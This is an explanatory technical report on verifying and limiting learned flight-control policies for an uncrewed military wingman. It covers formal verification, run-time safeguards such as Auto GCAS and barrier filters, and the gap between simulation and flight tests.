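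A simple model of the wingman's distance rule could have three states: clear of other aircraft, close to one, and in breach. Suppose that in any minute a clear wingman has a 1% chance of becoming close. A close one has a 90% chance of becoming clear again and a 0.1% chance of a breach, and otherwise stays close. Multiplying these probabilities through 60 steps gives a chance of about one in 1,500 that an hour's flight includes a breach. This result is exact for the model and needs no simulated flights, but it depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. If the chance of becoming close is really 2%, the chance of a breach is about one in 780.

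The number of states is the other difficulty. If engineers describe the wingman's situation with six quantities and divide each into 20 levels, the model has 64 million states. Checking the rule that the wingman must reach a requested position within 30 seconds multiplies that number by about 30, because each state must also include the number of seconds remaining. Marzari and colleagues conclude that exact checks of this kind are intractable for systems with many variables or long flights.

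### What each method guarantees

Marzari and colleagues compare methods by the strength of their guarantees and by whether they cover a single decision or a sequence. They call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. The table compares the methods described here by the same criteria.

| Method | Covers | What a positive result means | Main cost |
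|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint solving | One decision | No input in the set leads to a forbidden output | Time can grow exponentially with the number of units |
| Bound propagation | One decision | The same, but often there is no answer | Loose bounds |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | One decision | The same, usually with an answer if splitting continues long enough | The number of pieces can grow exponentially |
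| Probabilistic bounds | One decision | A forbidden output is unlikely, with a stated confidence | No certainty |
| Reachable sets | A flight of fixed length | The modelled aircraft can't reach an unsafe state in that time | Bounds loosen as the flight gets longer |
| Probabilistic model checking | Flights in a model with separate states | The probability of a breach in the model is below a limit | The number of states |
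| Barrier certificate | A flight of any length | The modelled aircraft never reaches an unsafe state | Finding the certificate and proving it |

Developers who find one counterexample often want to find all the others, so some tools map the whole region of inputs that lead to forbidden outputs. This is even harder. The survey reports that an exact map for a small collision-avoidance network took about an hour and three quarters. The PREMAP method covered 91% of the region in 13 seconds without including any safe inputs, and the sampling-based RF-ProVe covered about the same share in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation, PREMAP covered 79% in 11 minutes, and RF-ProVe covered 90% in about one minute with an error of 0.3%. The wingman's developers could use such a map to choose where to train further or to exclude a region from the operating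 conditions.

Verification has a serious gap for policies with memory. The wingman may need to remember an aircraft that has gone behind a hill, so its next action depends on both what it saw earlier and what it sees now. Marzari and colleagues explain that most tools ignore memory or consider only a fixed number of past steps. A tool that allows every conceivable memory may report a counterexample based on a memory no real flight could produce, and nobody has a general method for telling which memories are possible.

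### A robot checked state by state

A recent study shows what these methods can do for a policy on a real vehicle and how easily their results can mislead. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to cross a ten-metre square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. They trained it both to do well on average and to avoid especially bad runs. Its policy network takes 26 inputs, most of them laser distance readings. The network's hidden layers are only 26 units wide because the verification method can't handle large networks.

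At each state the robot passed through, the team assumed that every input could be wrong by up to 0.01 and computed a range guaranteed to contain the resulting speed and turn commands. They simulated the robot's next movement for nine combinations of commands from this range, and the state passed if none led to a collision. The check took about 2.5 seconds per state, or nearly four minutes per run.

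| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed the check | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Over 500 trials, the real robot's collision rate was almost five times the rate in simulation, but the share of states that passed the collision test hardly changed. He and colleagues read the stable share as a sign that the policy kept its safety margins on the real robot, and attribute the lower success rate to problems such as sensor noise and motor delays. But the test also missed whatever caused the extra collisions. It covers only the next movement and uses a simple model of how the robot moves. He and colleagues say that only the range of commands has a formal guarantee, and that the collision test does not prove safety in the closed loop.

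The check added information to the usual measures. One rival policy had the lowest average penalty for going near obstacles, yet it passed the check in fewer states and collided more often than the team's own policy. But the share of states that pass is a poor substitute for a collision rate. Another rival, trained without any safety constraint, passed in 98.4% of states and collided in 15% of runs, while the first rival passed in 97.4% and collided in 4%. The share is also measured per decision, and a run has about 90 states, so even the best policy averaged nearly one failed state per run.

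### How a correct proof can mislead

In the height example, the proof that the aircraft never reaches its floor is correct for the model, but the model leaves out any delay in the height readings. If each reading reaches the policy three seconds late, the policy keeps correcting errors that have already changed, and the aircraft swings further above and below its target each time. Even in still air, an aircraft that starts ten metres from its target height goes through the floor in less than two minutes. Engineers can add the delay to the model and repeat the proof, but only if they know about it. One set of checks in the 2026 competition, on the stability of a small drone, has a similar weakness because its model of the drone's motion is itself a network trained to approximate the flight equations. A proof about that network covers the real drone only if the engineers also account for the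 error in the approximation.

When an agent uses a camera, it is hard to specify every image it might receive. This was a problem in verifying a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, so the designers added a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene. The combined network has four inputs instead of one for every pixel, which makes it much easier to verify. But a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a wet taxiway at sunset if the generator never produces one.

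Rounding errors are a smaller problem, but they can still invalidate a proof. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in their solver, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee correct answers. The competition's organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because a property could be true exactly as written but false once a small tolerance was allowed. The wingman's developers can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that the climb command is always at least 0.01. If they round the network's weights to fit the aircraft's computer, they also need to repeat the proof for the rounded network.

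Verification tools have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. A false claim of proof is especially hard to notice because there is no counterexample to check. The competition therefore includes some networks with hidden counterexamples, and others built from logic puzzles with known answers. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, developers can at least run two unrelated tools on the same property.

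The property itself may also be wrong. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour their previous advice, even if that advice was to turn. The requirement was too strict in this case. One that is too weak would be more dangerous, because a successful proof gives nobody a reason to re-examine the requirement.

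Finally, if a tool runs out of time while checking the wingman's height rule, the result is undecided and is not evidence that the rule holds or fails. The developers can then split the inputs further, try another tool, prove the rule for a smaller set of conditions, or change the policy.

### Policies that are easier to verify

Changing the policy may be the most practical option, especially if the developers plan for it before training. A smaller network is easier to verify, as in the robot study, though it may be less capable. Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds work well on it, by computing the bounds during training and penalising the network when the bounds include a wrong answer.

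Training a network in this way can also make it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel's brightness, classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These numbers don't carry over to the wingman, which isn't a classifier, but its developers should expect a similar trade-off between performance and the size of the disturbances they can prove it withstands.

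A more radical option is to replace the network with rules that people can read. In a fuzzy rule system, several rules can apply at once to different degrees, and the output is their weighted average. Suppose the wingman has two rules:

- If the height is low, climb at 5 metres per second.
- If the height is high, descend at 3 metres per second.

At 300 metres or below, the height counts as fully low, and at 500 metres or above as fully high. In between, the weight w of the first rule falls steadily from 1 to 0. The command is then

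5w − 3(1 − w) = 8w − 3

The command is negative only when w is below 3/8, which happens above 425 metres. These two rules therefore never command a descent at heights below 425 metres, and an engineer can check this without special tools. At any height, the command lies between a descent at 3 metres per second and a climb at 5.

A fuzzy tree handles tasks that need many rules, such as flying a combat mission, by arranging small groups of rules in layers, so that the output of one group becomes an input to the next. Training can adjust the numbers in the rules while leaving their form readable. A large tree can still be hard to verify as a whole, because the number of combinations grows with the number of rules. However, engineers can examine each group separately and see which rule produced a bad command.

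Verifying readable rules still requires a model of the aircraft, because a command to climb doesn't prevent a breach if the aircraft is already descending too fast to recover. The delay that made the height proof fail would affect a fuzzy policy just as badly. The developers also have to check that the rules perform well enough to be useful. One compromise is to use a small, verified policy for keeping height and a larger network for tactics, but this works only if the larger network can't override the smaller policy near the ground.

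## Limiting the agent's actions while it runs

Tests, searches and proofs can all miss a fault in the wingman's policy, so the developers also fit the aircraft with run-time assurance, a separate and simpler safeguard that operates during flight. Several times a second, the policy proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether the aircraft could still follow its rules after taking it. If so, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the safeguard substitutes a command from a backup controller or a corrected version of the policy's command.

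*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why a run-time safeguard is attractive for controllers that engineers can't fully verify. The safeguard works the same way whatever the policy proposes, so engineers can verify it without understanding the policy and don't have to verify it again each time the policy is retrained. They still need some confidence in the policy itself, because a policy that kept triggering the safeguard would rarely finish its job, and one fault in the safeguard could then cause an accident.

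### Working out when to step in

A monitor that intervenes only when the wingman reaches its 300-metre floor is too late, because a descending aircraft can't stop descending at once. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't crashed yet but certainly will. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft in a smaller set of safe states, from which it can continue to stay above the floor.

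Suppose the wingman is descending at 100 metres per second and can accelerate upward at a net 30 metres per second squared, after gravity. While it stops descending, it loses

v² / (2a) = 100² / (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres

where v is the descent rate and a is the net upward acceleration. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull-up, the aircraft loses another 50 metres. The monitor must therefore act no lower than

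300 + 167 + 50 = 517 metres

The threshold must rise with the descent rate, because the stopping distance grows with the square of that rate. At 50 metres per second the monitor can intervene as late as 367 metres, but at 200 it must intervene by 1,067. The threshold must also allow for the time between checks. At ten checks a second, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second falls ten metres between checks, so the monitor should test where the proposed action would take the aircraft as well as where it is now.

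If either assumption is wrong, the aircraft breaks its floor even though the monitor acts exactly as designed:

| What happens after the monitor acts at 517 metres | Height lost | Lowest height |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 217 m | 300 m |
| Net acceleration is 20 m/s² instead of 30 | 300 m | 217 m |
| The delay is one second instead of half a second | 267 m | 250 m |
| Both are wrong | 350 m | 167 m |

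The calculation also assumes a steady descent during the half-second delay. If the policy is still pushing the nose down and the descent accelerates at 10 metres per second squared during that time, the aircraft's lowest point is about 282 metres.

The engineers could plan for the worst case in the table and set the threshold at 650 metres. An aircraft that performs normally would then level out at 433 metres, so it could never use the lowest 133 metres of its permitted airspace in a dive this fast. The engineers have to choose between a monitor that sometimes acts too late and one that often acts too early. Only better measurements of the aircraft would reduce both errors at once.

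### Switching to a backup

The simplest safeguard hands control to a backup controller when the monitor finds a proposed action unsafe. Engineers call this design a Simplex architecture. For the wingman, the backup might level the wings, pull up and then circle at a safe height.

The monitor can use a safe region that engineers worked out in advance, such as the one given by the height formula above. For complex vehicles, that region is often hard to calculate or much smaller than it needs to be, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight. It predicts where the proposed action would take the aircraft, then where the backup would take it from there. The action passes if the whole path obeys the rules and ends somewhere the aircraft can stay indefinitely, such as the circle. Simulation takes more onboard computing power, and longer predictions are more sensitive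 to noise and model errors.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup controller in this second approach doesn't have to succeed every time. If it fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft can still follow the last one that passed the check.

Switching can cause chatter, in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the policy and the backup. For example, the backup pulls the wingman up slightly, the monitor returns control to the policy, the policy dives again, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Chatter can wear out the moving parts that steer the aircraft. Engineers can reduce it by leaving the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as climbing to 600 metres.

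### Shielding in discrete settings

When an agent has a limited number of states and actions, engineers can calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state and restrict the agent to those. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) calls this preemptive shielding, although many writers use "shield" for any safeguard that operates while an agent trains.

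A coarse model of the wingman could divide the air above its floor into layers, numbered upward from 0, and measure its descent rate in layers per step. In each step, the wingman raises its descent rate by one, lowers it by one or keeps it, then drops by the new rate. Suppose it is in layer 3 and descending at two layers per step. If it keeps that rate, it drops to layer 1 and can still slow down and level off in layer 0. If it raises the rate to three, it drops to layer 0, and even if it slows down in the next step, it ends up two layers below the floor. The shield therefore stops the wingman from raising its descent rate in this state and leaves the other two actions available.

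To build the whole table, a program marks every state below the floor. It then marks every state in which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. Finally, it removes every action that leads from an unmarked state to a marked one. The result is exact for the model, but each added quantity multiplies the size of the table, as it does in probabilistic model checking. Shielding is therefore more practical for choosing between a few manoeuvres than for controlling throttle and bank angle directly.

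### Correcting the command as little as possible

A control barrier function lets the safeguard adjust the policy's command without replacing it completely. The function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the descending wingman, leaving out the delay,

h = z − 300 − v² / 60

where z is the height in metres and v is the descent rate. This is how far above its floor the aircraft would level out if it began a full pull-up now. At each step, the filter finds the command u that solves

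minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where u_agent is the command the policy proposed, dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The first part keeps the correction as small as possible. The second limits how fast the margin may shrink. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 50 metres can shrink by at most 50 metres per second, and a margin of 10 metres by at most 10. The permitted rate falls to zero at the edge, so the aircraft never crosses it.

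If u is the upward acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≥ 30 × (1 − αh/v)

At a descent rate of 100 metres per second and a margin of 100 metres, u must be at least zero, so the policy can no longer steepen the dive. At a margin of 50 metres, it must pull up at 15 metres per second squared or more. The filter then leaves a proposed 20 unchanged but replaces a proposed 5 with 15. With no margin left, the filter requires the full 30. It therefore intervenes earlier than a switch to a backup would, but more gently.

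The filter resembles the barrier certificates used in proofs, but a certificate covers one fixed policy, whereas the filter keeps any policy inside the boundary. Engineers still have to find a suitable h, and the condition must be possible to satisfy. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) used a barrier filter to keep teams of simulated robots apart during training. Some of the robots could approach an obstacle so fast that no available acceleration met the condition. For those robots, the filter allowed violations but kept them as small as possible. The filter could then keep running, but it no longer guaranteed safety in every state.

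Large teams also slow the calculation. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own condition. In the study, one joint calculation for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available between commands.

Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters correct smoothly and avoid chatter. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a weakness of barrier filters and favours switching when computing power is limited. The disagreement may come from implementation, since a filter that is smooth in theory can still jump when a computer updates its commands in steps. The wingman's developers could reasonably use both designs, with a barrier filter to keep its distance in formation, where an abrupt manoeuvre would move it out of position, and a backup pull-up to keep it above the floor.

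### Ground collision avoidance on fighters

The best military evidence for run-time assurance comes from aircraft with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detects when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up if the pilot doesn't. It compares the predicted path of a recovery with a digital terrain map. If that path would enter a safety buffer above the terrain, the F-16 version rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

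In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had fallen at an average of at least 270 metres a second. At that rate, the wingman's formula gives a stopping distance of more than 1,200 metres, so a person would have had little time to help.

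The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. To decide what counts as interference, the designers used a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers count a pull-up as a nuisance if the system could have waited at least 1.5 seconds longer and still missed the ground.

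According to the U.S. Air Force, development tests of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about one in 560 at 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory transferred the technology to the F-35 in 2019. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system on that aircraft prompts the pilot first and takes temporary control if there is no response.

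A count of saves leaves out needless pull-ups, so it can't show how well the 1.5-second limit works in service. Needless pull-ups matter because pilots can switch the system off, which leaves them without protection. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

Auto GCAS's record is encouraging for a learned wingman, since the system doesn't depend on who or what is flying. But trained pilots rarely dive at the ground, so it seldom has to act. A learned policy might fly close to its altitude floor on every sortie if doing so earned reward. The safeguard would then have to act far more often, including in situations that no pilot has created. Such a safeguard can also take a long time to mature. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research behind a system that recovers with one roll and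 one pull.

### Safety trips on the X-62A

The Air Force also uses a safeguard when learned agents fly the X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the 27 intercepts. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The system was shown to work in the late 1990s, and the Test Pilot School kept it unchanged when it added the computers for learned agents in 2022.

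Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting", because things still look bad at first and improve slowly. He credited the trips with keeping all these test flights at "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. This is good evidence that the trips let engineers try an unproven agent in the air, but weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because a trip or the pilot can rescue a flight that would otherwise have ended badly. Counting trips per flight hour would therefore tell engineers more about an agent than counting safe landings.

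The arrangement also doesn't transfer directly to an uncrewed aircraft. The X-62A's trips only have to make the aircraft safe enough for the pilot to take over, whereas the wingman's backup controller may have to fly that aircraft home.

The trips keep the aircraft within its safe flying limits, but not necessarily inside an area that a commander has assigned for one mission. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking operating limits set by their users. In the official account, Kohler doesn't say which limits the team tested, how often the agent approached them or whether it broke any. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, writes that the aircraft showed it can follow AI commands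 within user limits, but the official account supports only the claim that a test took place.

### Whether agents come to depend on the safeguard

Developers can use the safeguard during training as well as in flight. The policy then never crashes, but it can't learn from crashes either. If it proposes a dangerous dive and the safeguard substitutes a gentle one, the policy may earn a good reward and become more likely to propose dangerous dives.

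Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out whether this creates dependence, repeating each set-up with ten random starting points. The agents balanced a pendulum or docked one simulated spacecraft with another, under a speed limit that tightened as the two came closer. The researchers then tested the agents with the safeguard on and off. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and a safeguard that switches to a backup. In half the set-ups, the agent lost reward whenever the safeguard intervened during training.

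| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with safeguard on | Success with safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The researchers found that agents sometimes became dependent on the safeguard. Among agents trained in the same way, the random starting point alone could determine which ones did. A penalty for interventions made dependence less likely, and so did a switching safeguard with a precomputed safe region. The agents that most consistently performed well on their own had trained without a safeguard but with a penalty for breaking the rules. The wingman's developers can use this approach because they train the policy in a simulator.

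Dependence on the filter can be much more severe. In the robot teams that Gadipudi and colleagues studied, agents trained with the filter on, using a common learning method, collided in 98% of runs once it was off. The researchers then changed the training so that agents learned only from the corrected actions and also imitated the filter in artificial situations close to a collision, which safe training rarely produces. Agents trained this way that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 runs without a filter, but those that received information about the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of runs in the more crowded settings.

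Training without the safeguard also has drawbacks. In *FAITH* (2026), an agent that had not trained with the filter's corrections performed worse at its task when the filter was on, because it had not adapted to them. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), researchers switched off a safeguard and its penalty on three control tasks. The agents then had to issue commands more often, and on two of the tasks they strayed further from their targets. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of training with the safeguard from the benefit of having it switched on.

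*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that dependence isn't a problem if the filter stays on in use. This is true as long as the filter works, but dependence reduces the protection developers can claim. Suppose the wingman's safeguard fails on one in 1,000 of the sorties that need it. If the policy alone would break the floor on one sortie in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, the floor is broken about once in a million sorties. If the policy relies on the safeguard and proposes a breach on every sortie, the rate is one in 1,000. The developers should therefore test the policy in simulation with the safeguard off, and record how often the safeguard intervenes when it is on.

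### What the safeguard can't cover

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can check compliance in time from the aircraft's measurements. It can enforce limits on height and distance, but not rules that are hard to express as a formula, such as the ban on excessive harm to civilians.

The monitor also needs reliable sensors. If it and the policy use the same faulty altimeter, that one fault can make both fail. A safeguard that acts on bad data can also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll a fighter upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid this, the system checks its inputs and does not act if it detects a failure, but the aircraft then flies without protection. The wingman's developers have to decide what the wingman should do in that case, perhaps climb and return to base.

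Two safeguards can also conflict even when each is correct. If the wingman is diving near the edge of its area, the pull-up that keeps it above the minimum altitude may carry it over the boundary. One experimental design copies human pilots by dealing with the most critical danger first, even if that means breaking the less critical rule. A combined safeguard could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

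In combat, the safeguard may interrupt a correct manoeuvre. For example, suppose an enemy radar is guiding a missile towards the wingman, and the policy dives to 250 metres to put a hill between the aircraft and the radar. The safeguard pulls the aircraft back into the radar's view, as designed, and the missile hits it. By the standard for Auto GCAS, this pull-up would be a nuisance even in peacetime, because at 100 metres per second the aircraft could have waited another three seconds and still avoided the ground. An enemy who worked out the threshold might also force the wingman down to it and wait for the predictable climb.

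Auto GCAS gives pilots an off switch and a second mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The wingman's operator could have similar controls, but would need to use them before the missile arrived. The developers would also have to verify the safeguard at every floor the operator can select.

### The layers beneath the agent

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new uncrewed wingmen, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. The manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the cause to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company corrected the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May.

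According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, so the crash was not a failure of a learned agent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying and is separate from the mission software, the "AI pilot" that gives it directions.

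The accident matters for run-time assurance because a safeguard on the agent's commands usually relies on the same lower layers as the agent. When the wingman's monitor orders a pull-up, the autopilot still has to carry it out, and a wrong weight also makes the monitor miscalculate the stopping distance. Suppose the wings can produce an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared at the expected weight, which leaves the assumed 30 after subtracting gravity. If the aircraft is 25% heavier than its software believes, the same lift produces only 32, which leaves 22. The stopping distance grows from 167 to 227 metres, and the aircraft sinks 60 metres below its floor even though the policy, the monitor and the backup manoeuvre all worked as designed.

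The aircraft's weight and balance also change during a mission as it burns fuel and releases weapons. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reports that a YFQ-42A has launched a missile from its internal bay and that the Air Force has ordered the type into production. Engineers must verify a safeguard again when they change the autopilot below it or the aircraft's load, though they may not have to when they retrain the agent above it.

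## Moving from simulation to live flight tests

With a safeguard on board, engineers can fly a policy that they don't yet trust completely. They need to, because most of the evidence about the wingman so far comes from a simulator or a model of the aircraft. Engineers call the difference between an agent's behaviour in simulation and on the real vehicle the sim-to-real gap, and they can measure it only by testing the real vehicle. They usually move from simulation to flight in stages, replacing some simulated parts with real ones each time. If a new fault then appears, the parts that changed are the likely cause.

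### Replacing the simulator one part at a time

The wingman's developers might use five stages:

| Stage | What becomes real | Faults it can reveal | What should hold before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the policy | Broken rules and weak tactics | The policy keeps its rules over many thousands of runs |
| Real flight computer connected to the simulator | The computer and its software | Late data, wrong units, calculations that take too long | The policy makes the same decisions as before, on time |
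| Ground tests | The aircraft, standing still | Faulty wiring, controls that move the wrong way | The safety pilot can disconnect the policy every time |
| Flight against simulated targets | The air and the aircraft's motion | Errors in the model of the aircraft | Flight paths match the predictions, without rescues by the pilot or safeguard |
| Flight against live targets | Other aircraft, and the sensors that detect them | Missed or false detections, surprises from other pilots | The results meet the limits set for the intended use |

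The safety pilot can take control from the policy at any time. The wingman has no cockpit, so its safety pilot would sit at a ground station and depend on a radio link. The developers could first fly the policy in a crewed test jet, but that jet would handle differently from the wingman, so the results would only partly carry over.

*Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, whose agents were among those that flew the X-62A, describes a shorter version with three stages: simulation, tests with real aircraft hardware, and supervised flight. It gives some of the pass marks, all for fighting skill. An agent had to win more than 90% of the fights it started from an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. For safety, the company set limits at which an exercise would stop, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of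 1,000 feet from other aircraft. It wanted "near-zero" violations but doesn't say how many would have kept an agent from flying.

A team that modifies an aircraft to carry an agent should also check the aircraft before the agent takes over. The US Air Force did this with the F-16s it converted for agents to fly in its VENOM programme. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), an official military news report, simulation began in 2024, and months of ground tests covered the engines, the new equipment and the aircraft's fitness to fly. Pilots flew the jets in June 2026 to check that they still worked properly after the changes, and an agent took control in July.

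Some programmes test agents on small aircraft before full-size ones. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which aimed to build pilots' trust in combat autonomy, planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which coordinated the experiments, said that small drones would dogfight later that year and that an agent would fly an L-39 jet trainer against real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024. Losing a small drone costs little, but small drones handle differently from fighters, so they are better for checking software than for checking aerodynamics.

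### Where the gap comes from

The public accounts of fighter tests give few measurements of the gap between simulation and flight. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) gives much better ones, from a 2.9-kilogram drone that chases other drones using a camera in its nose. A conventional program uses the camera's detections to estimate the target's position and speed. The policy then sets the throttle and moves the control surfaces without an autopilot in between.

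One source of the gap is aerodynamics. A simulator calculates forces such as lift and drag from coefficients, which the team estimated from three flights. On a scale where 1 means a perfect fit, the model of lift scored about 0.8 on its best flight, but the model of sideways force never scored above 0.13. The team accepted this because it planned to use domain randomisation, which varies the simulated aircraft from one training run to the next so that the policy learns to fly a range of aircraft. By the end of training, the variation had reached 30% in either direction. The method makes a policy more cautious and less effective, and the team doesn't know whether it needed so much variation.

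After the flights, the team found a programming error that had made turning about twice as hard in the simulator as in reality. The policy had still intercepted targets in flight, which van Hamersveld and colleagues reasonably take as a sign of robustness. But it may not have coped with the opposite error, because a policy trained where turning is too easy might start its turns too late.

Delay is another source of differences between simulation and flight. During training the policy received 40 to 50 updates a second, but in early flights the drone's computer supplied only 10 to 20. At 30 metres per second, the drone travels 0.6 metres between updates at 50 a second, but three metres at 10 a second, which is as close as it had to come to its target for the team to count an interception. A ground test with the real flight computer could have revealed the lower update rate. Delay also affects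 the wingman's rule to stay 150 metres from other aircraft. If the wingman approaches another aircraft at 100 metres per second and its position data are 0.3 seconds old, the gap is 30 metres smaller than the data indicate, a fifth of the required distance.

The way people operate an agent can also differ from training. At first, the drone's policy took the time since the start of the engagement as an input, and this time was always short in training. On the real drone, the policy ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time therefore went far beyond any value from training, and the policy behaved unpredictably until the team removed this input. The simulator also ended each run at the moment of interception. In flight, the policy continued past the target and then turned sharply to find it again, although nobody had asked it to.

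Sensor errors also make the move to live flight harder, and random noise alone simulates them poorly. When the team added random errors to the simulated camera, the program that estimates the target's position smoothed most of them away. The team therefore added longer periods without any detections, as well as errors that lasted for many frames. This helped in one flight, in which the drone lost its real target for at least 1.7 seconds and still intercepted it. However, the simulator didn't include false detections, and in another flight the drone chased something that was probably a bird or another aircraft.

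Other aircraft are the hardest part to simulate, because people fly them. During early flights of the X-62A, pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers added this rule to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures. This approach uses flight experience to correct the training, whereas domain randomisation tries to prepare the policy for differences that nobody has measured yet.

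Some faults appear in both simulation and flight. The drone's policy swung its rudder from side to side in both, so the aircraft yawed constantly. The team tested several explanations but confirmed none. When they replaced the policy's rudder commands with a conventional controller in simulation, the drone intercepted almost as many targets. This behaviour would score perfectly in a comparison between simulation and flight, because it was the same in both.

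### From a drawn target to a real one

In the first flights against another drone, the team couldn't tell whether the policy or the camera was causing failures. It therefore wrote a program that added a virtual target to the camera data, at a position the team chose. The policy still had to fly a real aircraft, but it received nearly perfect detections, so the team could rule out the camera as the cause of any failure.

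| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | What happened in the other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | The drone turned away about 70 metres from the target |
| Virtual, moving at 8 metres per second | 8 | 4 | Two misses, by 5.6 and 7.3 metres. In two more, the drone steered away and the team stopped the attempt |
| Real drone, with a pilot trying to evade | 6 | 3 | One chase after the wrong object. The other two have no published cause |

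The team thinks the drone steered away from the moving target because its distance estimates went far beyond any in training. It suspected that the same fault caused the failure with the stationary target, but couldn't check because it hadn't recorded the estimates on that flight.

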